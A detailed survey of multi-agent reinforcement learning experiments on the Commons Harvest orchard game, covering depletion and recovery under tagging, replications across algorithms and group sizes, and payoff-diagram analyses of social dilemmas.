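Perolat and colleagues called the first phase "naïvety". It lasted about 900 episodes, and apples were plentiful throughout. The agents began by acting at random. Only four of the eight actions move an agent to another square, and random moves often cancel one another out, so the agents drifted slowly and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples easily grew back fast enough to replace the ones eaten. The group's efficiency was already close to the highest level it would reach.

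As training continued, the agents learned to head for areas with more apples. They also gave up tagging, which brought them no benefit while apples were plentiful, and peace rose steadily. Perolat and colleagues attribute the rise to learning. The falling exploration rate probably contributed too, since it reduced how often agents fired at random.

Sustainability was already declining during this phase. The agents were collecting apples earlier in the episode, but the total harvest was still high, so someone who looked only at each agent's return would have had little reason to worry.

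The second phase, "tragedy", began at around episode 900. By then the agents were harvesting so fast that the apples had no time to grow back. Sustainability dropped suddenly and efficiency fell steeply. In a video of the policies learned after 1,100 episodes, the orchard is bare by about step 500, and nothing more can grow before the episode ends. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had at the start of training, when the agents moved at random.

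The agents' returns therefore fell in the depleted phase. Efficiency is the sum of their returns divided by the length of the episode, so if efficiency halves, the average agent's return halves as well. In this phase, the agents harvested fast at the start of each episode and then had nothing to collect for the rest of it.

The agents did not immediately learn from poor returns to slow down, because every episode began with a full orchard, where an agent slower than its neighbours would get fewer of the apples.

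The third phase, "maturity", began around episode 1,500, when efficiency and sustainability started to recover. Peace declined over the same period. The agents had learned that when apples were scarce, tagging a rival could save an apple that the rival would otherwise have eaten. They then began tagging one another when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were fairly abundant. In a video of the policies learned after 3,900 episodes, the stock lasts for the whole episode.

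Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their levels before the collapse. After thousands of episodes, the group was therefore collecting only a little more than when its members had learned almost nothing.

### Why the harvest recovered

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a fall in the number of active agents. A tagged agent cannot harvest for 25 steps, so frequent tagging reduces the effective population and, with it, harvesting pressure. The remaining agents can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the stock.

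A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little tagging might be enough to prevent depletion. Suppose an orchard can supply two apples per step, and each of twelve skilled agents can pick one every five steps. Together they take 2.4 apples per step, more than the orchard can replace. Now suppose rivals tag each agent, on average, after every 100 steps in play, and each tag removes the agent for 25 steps. An average of 9.6 agents are then in play, and they take 1.92 apples per step, just below the limit. That would require about 96 hits per episode, or eight for each agent. Time spent chasing and aiming would slow the harvest further.

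This also helps explain why the agents learned to tag before they learned to hold back. An agent that removes a rival from a contested apple can eat the apple within a few steps, so the reward soon follows the action. If it spares an apple instead, the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others. Tagging helped the group by reducing the harvest, but it could do so without any agent valuing that effect.

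To test the explanation, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same open map with the tagging beam disabled. Sustainability ended considerably lower than in the original run, and the agents often exhausted their resources before the episode ended. More training did not bring the same recovery.

The comparison is good evidence that the recovery depended on tagging, but it doesn't show how tagging helped. Tagging reduced the number of harvesters, and it could also have let agents keep others away from particular patches, which would give them a reason to leave some apples there. Perolat and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these effects, such as removing agents at random for 25 steps at the same overall rate. If random removal had produced the same recovery, the smaller number of harvesters would have been enough to explain it.

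Perolat and colleagues explain that the stock survives in the third phase mainly because the agents keep removing one another from the game. Some later descriptions make this phase sound more cooperative than it was. Caftory and colleagues, who also reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN, write that agents in this phase adopt more sustainable strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the commons.

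### One agent with the beam

Perolat and colleagues next asked whether an agent would look after part of the orchard if it could keep the others out. Economists call a resource that only one owner can use a private good. The lone agent on the small map had one by default, but an agent in a group would have to secure one by force.

The researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. They trained the group several times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. They then compared each agent's return with the size of its range, measured by how widely its positions varied.

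The agent with the beam learned to control a territory. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples per episode. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the other eleven agents depleted the rest, which was most of the map. Perolat and colleagues note that people have arrived at similar territorial arrangements in real fisheries and in laboratory games.

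This run comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of exclusion. All twelve agents used the same algorithm, received the same reward for an apple and shared the same orchard, but only the one that could defend its apples kept them growing.

Removing nearby rivals would have increased the agent's harvest even if it had eaten every apple in reach, so its higher return is not by itself evidence of restraint. The healthy stock in its territory is stronger evidence, but Perolat and colleagues document it only with a description and a video of a typical episode. Their plot shows only returns and ranges. They also had to build in the agent's advantage, so the run doesn't show that one agent in a group of equals would manage to take over a territory on an open map.

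### Walls and inequality

The researchers therefore went back to giving all agents the same abilities, including tagging, and changed the map instead. They built four maps based on the same four regions. An agent can defend a region with one entrance more easily than a region with several, and a region without walls is the hardest to defend. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples and differed only in how easily an agent could shut others out. On the fourth, the apples in the top left region were closer together and so grew back faster.

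The easier it was to exclude others, the more unequal the returns were. To see whether the same agent stayed ahead, Perolat and colleagues identified the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards through the rest of training.

| Map | Entrances to each region | Apples | The early leader's advantage after episode 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | 1 | Same arrangement as on the next two maps | Temporary |
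| Several entrances | 3 | Same arrangement | None |
| No interior walls | Open on all sides | Same arrangement | None |
| Single entrance, unequal regions | 1 | Denser in the top left region | Lasting |

The researchers chose this agent because it had done best in the first 1,000 episodes, so only later episodes can show whether its advantage was real. On the two maps where exclusion was difficult, the lead disappeared. On the basic single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to guard a region took a large share of the rewards for a long time, but its advantage eventually faded. Where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

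Two agents with the same algorithm and abilities could thus end up with very different returns on these maps, depending partly on when each learned to guard an entrance and which region it happened to hold. If four agents each held one of the four regions and shared all the apples equally, while the other eight got nothing, the equality metric would be only 0.33.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in privatised zones than elsewhere. However, they report only equality and rewards for the walled maps, not sustainability, so the main evidence for this conclusion from the group experiments is the run with a single tagger. The walled maps do show that exclusion can concentrate the harvest among a few agents.

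### Competence without higher returns

Perolat and colleagues thought the most interesting aspect of their model for reinforcement learning research was that tracking individual rewards during training is not enough to characterise the state of the system, even though each agent learns only from its own reward. They add that their results illustrate how agents that learn at the same time can keep improving in "competence" without improving their expected discounted returns. Learning can even lower those returns if the agents become good enough at harvesting to deplete the commons.

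A training curve is usually easier to read for a single agent than for a group. If a single agent's return goes up, the agent has improved, as the lone agent did on the small map. In a group, an agent's return also depends on what the others have learned, so a low return alone doesn't show whether the agent harvests badly. Early in training, it may mean that the agent cannot yet find apples. During the collapse, it may mean that twelve good harvesters have harvested them all by the middle of the episode.

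Perolat and colleagues go further and state that they could not have detected such events without the social outcome metrics and their other analyses. That claim is too strong for the fall in returns. Efficiency is just the sum of the agents' returns divided by a constant, so anyone who plotted all the returns would have seen them fall. The extra measures help identify the cause. A drop in sustainability shows that the harvest has moved to the beginning of the episode, and a decline in peace during the recovery shows that the agents have started to remove one another.

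The researchers inferred the agents' competence from how directly they went for dense patches and how quickly they emptied the orchard, but did not measure it separately from their behaviour in the group. A more direct test would have been to take an agent from the tragedy phase and place it among beginners in a full orchard. If it had collected far more than they did, this would have shown that its skill had increased even though its return in its own group had fallen. The test would also have removed the effect of the exploration rate. An agent that acts at random most of the time harvests slowly even if it has already learned a good policy, so part of the speed-up before the collapse may have come from the agents acting more often on what they already knew.

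They also concluded, more hopefully, that trial and error may be a powerful way to bring about sustainable use of a commons. The recovery supports this only in part. The agents reached a state in which the apples lasted, without negotiating and without anyone designing the solution. But they got there by fighting, and when the researchers removed the beam, the agents still learned by trial and error but harvested much less sustainably.

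### The reviewers' objections

The conference that accepted the paper by Perolat and colleagues published three reviews of it, all broadly favourable. One reviewer considered the use of social outcome metrics to draw conclusions about the agents' behaviour a new and valuable contribution. The criticisms concerned what others would need in order to check the results.

The most important review comment was about the graph of the three phases. The reviewer asked how many runs it averaged and what the shaded area around the curves represented. Perolat and colleagues answered neither question in the published conference version, although they make clear that other results, such as those with a single tagger, come from several runs. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the main result, the collapse and recovery, happened in every run, or how much the turning points at episodes 900 and 1,500 varied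 between runs.

Two reviewers asked for the source code, and one of them also complained that readers needed the supplementary material to understand large parts of the paper. Both versions of the paper link to videos of the agents but not to code, so anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment had to rebuild the game from its description.

The same reviewer questioned the choice of tagging over fines. Perolat and colleagues had argued that removal from the game was more realistic, but the reviewer did not see why it was more than a different incentive, and wanted to see how learning would differ with a penalty instead.

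The objection affects the central result. If the recovery came from having fewer agents in play, fines could not produce it in the same way, because a fined agent stays in the orchard. Fines would have to change how the agents harvest. Hughes and colleagues later built a version with fines, but they also changed the learning algorithm, the number of agents and the regrowth rule, so the effect of the fines can't be separated from those other changes.

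One reviewer thought the game simple enough for a linear method and noted that the network "isn't deep". Another wanted a quantitative comparison with earlier work, but Perolat and colleagues had compared their results with the social-science literature only in words. A third suggested letting agents recognise which neighbours could tag, to see whether they would form alliances or keep their distance.

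One reviewer also objected to a passage on human cognition near the end, where Perolat and colleagues suggested that simple adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more to success or failure "than previously appreciated". The reviewer doubted that any behavioural economist would ignore either factor. In the conference version, Perolat and colleagues instead suggested that trial and error, without advanced cognitive abilities, may sometimes be enough. The version with the appendix still contains the original wording.

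### Inconsistencies in the paper

Perolat and colleagues give the length of an episode as 1,000 steps in their description of the game and in the appendix, but as 1,100 steps when they describe the collapse. A steady harvest would score about 500 for sustainability in the shorter episode and about 550 in the longer one. Either way, if the orchard is bare by step 500, the agents have nothing to harvest for at least half of the episode.

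The beam is 10 squares long in the caption to the main graph and 20 in the appendix, with a width of 5 in both. This difference could matter more, because the longer beam covers twice the area and reaches as far as the agent can see. An agent with the longer beam could defend a larger territory, and a group of them might remove one another more often. Anyone trying to reproduce the recovery would need to know which length the researchers used.

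They also define efficiency in words as an average over players, but their formula divides the group's total by the number of steps. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, the two versions differ by a factor of about 83, which changes the scale of the graph but not its shape. They report twelve agents for the run with a single tagger and for the walled maps, but don't repeat the number where they describe the three phases.

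## Does the result hold with other algorithms and group sizes?

Perolat and colleagues reported two results, and either could hold without the other. Their agents depleted the orchard once they learned to harvest quickly, and the harvest later recovered when the agents began tagging one another. Other researchers have since found depletion with several algorithms, in groups as small as two. Recovery is much rarer; Caftory and colleagues saw it again with DQN, the original algorithm, but nobody has reported it for PPO or other methods that learn only from recent experience.

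### The same reward with DQN and PPO

Caftory and colleagues trained five agents on the individual reward with each algorithm. With DQN, they reproduced the collapse and the recovery, but their published curve comes from a single run. With PPO, the agents over-harvested and continued to do so even after prolonged training. The researchers describe this failure as robust across hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), but they list only one configuration.

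They suggest that the difference lies in what each algorithm does with old experience. A DQN agent keeps learning from stored past steps, whereas a PPO agent in their configuration collects 512 steps, trains on them twice and discards them. Once every agent is greedy, all the new data come from an orchard they are stripping, and nothing in those data shows that harvesting more slowly could bring more reward. A DQN agent may still be learning from earlier episodes in which the apples lasted.

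This is a reasonable guess, but Caftory and colleagues did not test it separately. They cite other work in which a store of old experience improved PPO when rewards were rare. Giving PPO such a store in the orchard, or shrinking DQN's until it held only the latest episodes, would test the guess directly.

There are also reasons to doubt it. Every episode starts with a full orchard, so PPO agents keep seeing healthy patches, though they stop seeing them late in an episode and stop seeing neighbours that leave apples alone. In the 2017 experiment, about 600 episodes, or 600,000 steps per agent, passed between the start of the collapse and the start of the recovery. A store smaller than that would have held nothing from the plentiful phase by the time the harvest recovered. The old experience is also misleading in one respect, because it records what restraint earned when neighbours were slow,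 and they have since become fast.

In any case, the 2017 recovery did not depend on the agents learning restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a paper on reputation among learning agents, attributes it to the exclusion of competitors, which agrees with the original experiment without the beam. So it may be more useful to ask why PPO agents fail to learn to tag. They may stop trying. The 2017 DQN agents kept occasionally firing the beam at random, so they could discover that tagging increased their reward once apples were scarce. PPO does not guarantee random actions, and it can push the probability of firing close to zero while apples are plentiful and tagging wastes time. Its objective does include a bonus for varied behaviour, but Caftory and colleagues reduced the weight of that bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 during training. Neither this explanation nor theirs has been tested. Forcing PPO agents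 to take a fixed share of random actions would be an easy way to check this one.

### Depletion without recovery in other experiments

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used ordinary PPO as a baseline for agents that care about one another. Seven agents, with no shared networks, learned from their own rewards in a version of Commons Harvest. Over eight random seeds, the group's total return averaged 211 ± 2, and the agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average. If they harvested at a steady rate until the apples ran out, the orchard was bare before step 100. Returns were nearly equal across agents, averaging about 30 each, with about 28 for the agent that earned least.

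These agents could see the whole map, so depletion doesn't require a restricted view, though a restricted view might still make it more likely. Training lasted 5 million steps (5,000 episodes), well past the point at which the 2017 harvest began to recover.

Two agents can be enough to deplete a shared resource. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a pair on the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues with A2C, a close relative of A3C. With individual rewards, the pair's total return rose quickly to a peak, then fell and settled well below it. By the end of training, hardly any apples were left when an episode ended. This comparison used only one random seed, so it shows that a pair can deplete the orchard but not how often that happens.

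In both of these experiments the beam only fines its target, so the agents could not have recovered by reducing the number of harvesters, and the lack of recovery is weak evidence about the algorithm. The PPO runs by Caftory and colleagues are more informative because their beam removes agents. The beam in the Melting Pot game also removes agents, and another group of researchers varied the number of players in that game.

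### Adding players one at a time

For *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues started with a single PPO agent in Commons Harvest and added players one by one until there were seven. They trained for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each group size and repeated the sequence with five random seeds. Each agent had its own network. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on the single-player game, so the agents could harvest competently before other players were added.

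| Players | Outcome with individual rewards |
|---|---|
| 1 | The highest total return of any group size |
| 2 to 4 | Good total returns in all five seeds |
| 5 to 7 | Collapse: the agents quickly eat all the apples and nothing regrows |

Willis and colleagues explain the collapse with the externality argument. An agent bears about a quarter of the loss from slower regrowth when there are four players, and about a seventh when there are seven. At some point that share becomes too small to keep the agent from overharvesting.

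The high total for a single agent also fits this explanation, because a sole user suffers all the later losses from its own overharvesting. In principle, a larger group could always match that total if one member harvested and the others did not. The researchers attribute larger groups' shortfall partly to incentives and partly to the difficulty of coordinating.

However, adding players to a fixed map both spreads the losses from over-harvesting across more agents and speeds up the total harvest. Seven agents that each pick at the same speed remove apples 75% faster than four do, while the trees regrow by the same rule. A group could therefore deplete the orchard through its combined speed alone, without any change in how each member weighs its own losses. The layout may also matter. Four agents can each work one of the four large patches mostly alone, but a fifth has to share one or use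 a small patch. The collapse does begin with the fifth player, but that may be a coincidence, and nobody has tested this explanation on a map with a different number of patches.

Researchers could separate crowding from incentives by enlarging the orchard in proportion to the group. Willis and colleagues did something similar in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. They scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players, and the total return rose steadily and never collapsed. They report no such scaling for the orchard, and the two games differ too much for one to serve as a control for the other. Even a larger orchard would be an imperfect test, because agents that are further apart also interfere with one another less.

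The order of training could also have affected the results, because the six-player and seven-player groups began with policies that had already collapsed with five players. But the researchers also put agents trained alone straight into the seven-player game, and with individual rewards these did not learn to cooperate either. The seven-player result therefore doesn't depend on adding players gradually.

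The good results for small groups may depend on the agents' earlier training, though. The two-player stage started with agents that had learned in an orchard where restraint increased their reward, while the pair trained by Wei and colleagues started without that training and depleted its apples. The regrowth rule, map, beam and algorithm also differed between the two experiments. Since the collapse at five players was observed on one map with one way of training, it doesn't establish a general limit on how many learners can share a resource.

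### Memory, shared networks and other settings

The 2017 DQN agents had no memory, but memory alone does not seem to prevent depletion. Depletion also occurred in the experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, where all the agents had an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

Mohamed and colleagues compared agents with and without memory when each agent saw only the 15 by 15 squares around it. The clearest figures are for agents that also learned from estimates of how well the others were doing. In the orchard, a group of these agents collected 646 apples per episode without memory and 482 with it. Ordinary PPO collected 187. In Clean Up, memory instead raised the total from about 1,280 to 1,725. The researchers suspected that the agents with memory in the orchard needed more training, but when they doubled it to 14 million steps,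 the results for their own method barely changed.

Sharing one network among the agents makes little visible difference to depletion. In the main PPO experiments of Guo and colleagues, seven agents shared a network. With individual rewards, they left on average fewer than one apple on the open map and fewer than two on the maps with rooms that agents can defend. In experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Mohamed and colleagues, agents with separate networks also stripped the orchard.

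A shared network doesn't by itself encourage restraint, because the learning rule still credits each agent only for its own apples. Whatever one agent learns spreads immediately to the rest, whether it is restraint or greed.

Sharing a network can still change what agents learn in other dilemmas. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, all using a single DQN. Each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 1 + D and the cooperator loses D, so a larger D makes cooperation harder to sustain. The more the agents explored early in training, the smaller D had to be for cooperation to survive.

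Weng and Lee then divided the agents among ten networks. With strong exploration, the largest D that cooperation could withstand stopped falling and partly recovered, but the divided population cooperated much less overall. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as surviving if it stayed above 55% with one network, and had to lower that threshold to 15% with ten. Giving the single network both the current level of exploration and the progress of training as input helped more, and cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Agents in the orchard also lack any direct sign of how far their neighbours' learning has progressed. However, the grid game has no stock that can run out, so it cannot show whether the same information would reduce the depletion of apples.

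Small changes to the learning signal can affect the result even when each agent is rewarded only for its own earnings. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose reward differed only in how it weighted their own earnings, with no information about other agents. The group's total return rose from 211 to 302, and agents ate the average apple at step 108 instead of step 46. The results varied widely between seeds, and most of the episode was still barren. Even so, part of any improvement over ordinary PPO may come from how the reward is scaled rather than from taking other agents into account.

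A more serious gap is that none of these experiments varied the discount factor on its own, although in theory it strongly affects whether leaving the last apple is worthwhile. Caftory and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both used 0.99, the same value as in 2017. The evidence on episode length is only slightly better. Agents depleted the orchard in episodes of 1,000 and of 2,000 steps, but in different experiments with different maps and settings.

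### A rebuild with ten agents

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt the 2017 game at AI Safety Camp. They kept the original tagging beam and trained ten agents separately on individual rewards. They ran one trial without tagging, one with tagging, and one with tagging in which agents could also see the reputation scores of others in view.

An agent's score fell when it tagged another agent or picked an apple, and fell most when the apple was isolated, because losing an isolated apple does the most harm to regrowth. The score rose when the agent passed near an apple without picking it. The researchers hoped that agents would learn to tag greedy neighbours and spare careful ones. Agents tagged one another slightly less often with the score than without it, but total reward, sustainability and equality hardly changed. It was also unclear whether greedier agents were tagged more often.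 The score did not affect anyone's reward, so an agent would use it only if it discovered that tagging greedy agents brought more reward than tagging whoever was closest.

In the rebuild, tagging raised total reward but lowered sustainability. In 2017, by contrast, Perolat and colleagues found lower sustainability when they disabled the tagging beam. Tagging can raise reward while lowering sustainability because sustainability depends only on when apples are collected. For example, a group without tagging that spread 300 apples evenly over 1,000 steps would score about 500, while a group with tagging that collected 400 apples at a steady rate and ran out at step 700 would score about 350.

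The contradiction carries little weight. The write-up is an informal blog post with graphs but no numbers in the text, and it doesn't name the learning algorithm. With only one trial per condition, the effect of tagging can't be separated from chance. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that their agents behaved too much alike for a reputation to be informative. They also spent most of the project building the game, which left little time to try other versions of the score.

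| Study | Algorithm | Agents | Effect of the beam | Depletion | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | DQN | 12 | Removes target | Yes | Yes, with tagging |
| Caftory and colleagues | DQN | 5 | Removes target | Yes | Yes, in one published run |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | 5 | Removes target | Yes | No |
| Willis and colleagues | PPO with memory | 1 to 4 | Removes target | No | Not applicable |
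| Willis and colleagues | PPO with memory | 5 to 7 | Removes target | Yes | None reported |
| Guo and colleagues | PPO, shared network | 7 | Makes target respawn | Yes | None reported |
| Mohamed and colleagues | PPO | 7 | Fines target | Yes | None reported |
| Wei and colleagues | A2C with memory | 2 | Fines target | Yes, one seed | No |
| Dougherty and colleagues | Not stated | 10 | Removes target | Yes, no figures given | None reported |

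## Conflict of interest or failure to coordinate: evidence from payoff diagrams

Agents may empty an orchard because their interests conflict or because they fail to coordinate, and the empty orchard alone doesn't show which. Their interests conflict if harvesting less would have lowered an agent's reward whatever its neighbours did, but the problem is coordination if harvesting less would have raised that reward as long as the others also held back. Agents with a coordination problem may only need a way to settle on the same behaviour, whereas a conflict of interest lasts until something changes the payoffs.

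### Two small games

Suppose two agents share a patch, and each either holds back or takes more. The tables show one agent's payoff, using invented numbers. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Own choice | Other holds back | Other takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Take more | 4 | 1 |

An agent earns one extra unit by taking more, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore take more and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

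The second game, a stag hunt, changes only one payoff. An agent that takes more while its neighbour holds back earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the patch dies before the agent has gained much.

| Own choice | Other holds back | Other takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Take more | 2 | 1 |

Each agent now does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and mutual overuse are both Nash equilibria, and with these numbers holding back has the higher expected payoff if the other agent is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two agents that end up with a payoff of 1 each have failed to coordinate in the strict sense, since a better equilibrium was available and neither would have gained by leaving it.

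### Building a Schelling diagram

The orchard has no such table, because an agent there makes a thousand small choices per episode. Researchers get round this by treating an agent's whole policy as a single choice between two alternatives. They plot the results in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who used such diagrams in 1973 for decisions like whether to wear a hockey helmet, where the payoff depends on how many others do the same. A simulated diagram takes four steps:

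1. Train two kinds of policy, one restrained ("cooperators") and one greedy ("defectors"), and then stop their learning.
2. Fill the game with every possible mix of the two. Seven agents give eight mixes, from no cooperators to seven.
3. Run many episodes of each mix and average the returns of each kind.
4. Plot the two averages against the number of other agents that cooperate.

At each point on the horizontal axis, the higher line marks the better choice for one more agent. If the defectors' line is higher everywhere, the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If the lines cross, the best choice depends on what the others do.

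### Fear and greed

Hughes and colleagues used these two lines to define a sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies and not single moves. Their formulas sometimes count all the cooperators and sometimes only the other ones. If k always counts the others, C(k) is a cooperator's average return and D(k) a defector's, the conditions for N agents are:

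- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- At least one of two further properties holds. **Fear** means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, so defecting pays if few others cooperate. **Greed** means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large, so defecting pays even if nearly everyone else cooperates.

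The prisoner's dilemma above has both fear (1 is better than 0) and greed (4 is better than 3). The stag hunt has only fear. A two-player game with only greed is called Chicken (*Fairness over Equality*, 2026). In Chicken, an agent gains by taking more when its neighbour is restrained, but does better to hold back when the neighbour is already taking more.

In larger groups, fear and greed describe only the two ends of the diagram. For defection to always be the better choice, the defectors' line must also be higher everywhere in between.

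Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting earns the most over a short enough period. The orchard meets this condition because, over a single step, eating an apple always earns more than leaving it.

### Diagrams of tagging

Perolat and colleagues drew the first diagrams of this kind for the orchard, but they mainly compared agents that tag with agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix, so in equilibrium all twelve agents tag. The group's total return was highest when five agents tagged and seven didn't, although one reviewer of the paper thought the curve peaked at six of each.

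The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, while apples were still plentiful, every agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others, probably because the switch left more competitors in play. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already not tagging, another switch still hurt the non-taggers but helped the remaining taggers, perhaps because fewer agents were firing at them.

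Perolat and colleagues describe the horizontal axis inconsistently, as the number of other non-taggers in one passage and as the number of all non-taggers in the group in another. If it is the number in the whole group, a non-tagger that starts tagging reduces that number by one, so its return should be compared with the taggers' return one point to the left. Tagging is still the better choice everywhere if the gap between the lines is larger than the change from one point to the next.

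These results show a conflict of interest over tagging, but not whether an agent would gain by harvesting less, because an agent that never tags may strip a patch as fast as one that does. The group's total was lower with twelve non-taggers than with seven.

Perolat and colleagues also published diagrams for fast and slow agents, for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and for large and small neural networks, but didn't discuss them. The comparison of fast and slow agents is the most relevant to restraint, because a slow agent can't take apples as quickly.

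*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports a payoff table for a two-agent version of the game in which defecting means stunning the other agent as well as harvesting. A lone defector earned about 0.9 per step. Its victim averaged −0.01, because it was stunned most of the time and every step carried a penalty of 0.01. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with both fear and greed, but here too defection combines aggression with overharvesting. The pattern also depends on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow.

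### Diagrams of harvesting

Hughes and colleagues created cooperators for their five-agent Harvest game by changing the environment so that some agents could not gather apples in sparse areas. The resulting payoff diagram met their conditions for a social dilemma. But these cooperators had to leave a lone apple even when a rival was about to take it, so the diagram measures the reward agents give up by obeying a fixed rule, which may be more than they would give up with flexible restraint.

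Willis and colleagues compared learned policies in seven-player Commons Harvest. The defectors had learned from their own rewards and typically took the last apple in a patch. The cooperators, which had trained with partly shared rewards, were more restrained. The payoffs had the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. Over 225 episodes for each mix of cooperators and defectors, an agent earned more with the defectors' policy, however many others cooperated. But the group's total rose with every additional cooperator, and all agents did better if everyone cooperated than if nobody did.

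In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual rewards. The payoffs on all three harvest maps showed fear but not greed, as in a stag hunt. An agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but better by cooperating if all the others cooperated.

On the open map, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns, because it tended to take the last apple in each patch. The cooperators also tended to harvest less when a defector was present. On the closed map, it took more than one defector to do severe damage. A defector that had emptied one of the two rooms still had to find the entrance to the other.

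*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) builds a similar fragility into a formal model. Cooperators harvest exactly as much as the resource can sustain and defectors take more, so even one defector eventually destroys the resource. A lone cooperator does slightly worse than if it also defected, which is the fear property. But the model assumes this fragility, so it isn't evidence that the orchard is equally fragile.

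| Source | Agents | Policy labelled "defector" | Pays if all others cooperate? | Pays if all others defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | Tags | Yes | Yes |
| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | 2 | Stuns and harvests | Yes | Yes |
| Willis and colleagues | 7 | Depletes patches | Yes | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, SocialJax | 7 | Depletes patches | No | Yes |

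### Why the harvesting diagrams disagree

The most likely explanation for the disagreement between Willis and colleagues and SocialJax is the choice of policies. Both used seven agents and the same regrowth chances, so those can't explain it. SocialJax also changed some of the map layouts, which could affect how much damage one defector does, and its beam works differently.

A defector profits from its neighbours' restraint only if it can take more than they do without ruining the orchard for itself. Willis and colleagues first trained their defectors alone, where restraint increased their reward, and then put them in the seven-player game. These defectors may have kept some of that restraint and taken extra apples without destroying every patch immediately. The SocialJax defectors learned alongside other greedy agents in an orchard that was soon bare, so they had little experience of patches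 that last. If such an agent strips one patch after another among cooperators, it soon runs out of apples too. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the defectors between the two experiments.

The cooperators' skill could also affect the diagram. A policy may earn less because it spares apples or because it harvests badly, and the diagram doesn't distinguish the two. If one kind of cooperator harvests less skillfully than another, defection will look more profitable by comparison.

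The two results are also not equally strong evidence about greed. A single policy that earns more by breaking mutual restraint is enough to show that restraint is not an equilibrium, and Willis and colleagues found one for their cooperators. Showing that mutual restraint is an equilibrium would require ruling out every profitable deviation. The SocialJax diagram rules out only one kind of defector, so a better exploiter might still gain.

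Even if the open map is a stag hunt, restraint would be hard to reach. Suppose restraint benefits an agent only if all six other agents also hold back, and each does so independently with a probability of 90%. The chance that all six hold back is then only 53%. If each agent's probability is 50%, the chance falls to 1 in 64. An agent that starts to spare apples early in training will therefore rarely benefit from it.

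Discounting adds another difficulty, because the diagrams show average returns over whole episodes, while the agents learn from discounted returns. In an invented example, a restrained agent eats one apple every ten steps for 1,000 steps, and a defector eats three every ten steps but exhausts the orchard after 200 steps. The restrained agent collects 100 apples and the defector 60, so the diagram shows no greed. But with the discount factor of 0.99 used in 2017, the restrained agent's harvest is worth about 10 at the start of the episode and the defector's about 26. A game can thus look like a stag hunt over a full episode and still reward defection in the discounted returns that the agents learn to maximise.

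### Low returns without a conflict of interest

Agents can also do badly because they fail to learn what is best for themselves. Willis and colleagues found an example in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which a red mushroom gives 1 unit of reward to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2 units, divided equally among all five. An agent gets more immediate reward from a red mushroom, since its share of a green one is only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later benefits when others eat the new ones.

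Even a selfish agent generally earned more with the supposedly cooperative policy. The group's total was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet the researchers' definition of a social dilemma. Yet PPO agents that trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Agents learned to value the green ones only if they had begun in smaller groups, where each agent's share of the reward was larger.

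Depletion in the orchard could in principle have the same cause, which is why payoff diagrams are useful. In the diagram by Willis and colleagues, the depleting agents earned more than they would have by switching to the restrained policy, so a failure to learn their own interests can't fully explain their behaviour.

### Different algorithms, different incentives

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a payoff diagram can depend on the learned policies. Four agents control valves on a shared water supply. The supply starts at 0.5, and each open valve draws 0.025 per step. In the test game, 0.055 flows in at every step, so the supply lasts about 11 steps if all the valves stay open. Unlike apples, the water returns at a constant rate however little remains.

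The researchers trained agents at different refill rates. They labelled a policy cooperating if it kept its valve closed more than 35% of the time and defecting if less than 25%. Then they mixed the policies and drew a diagram for each of seven algorithms.

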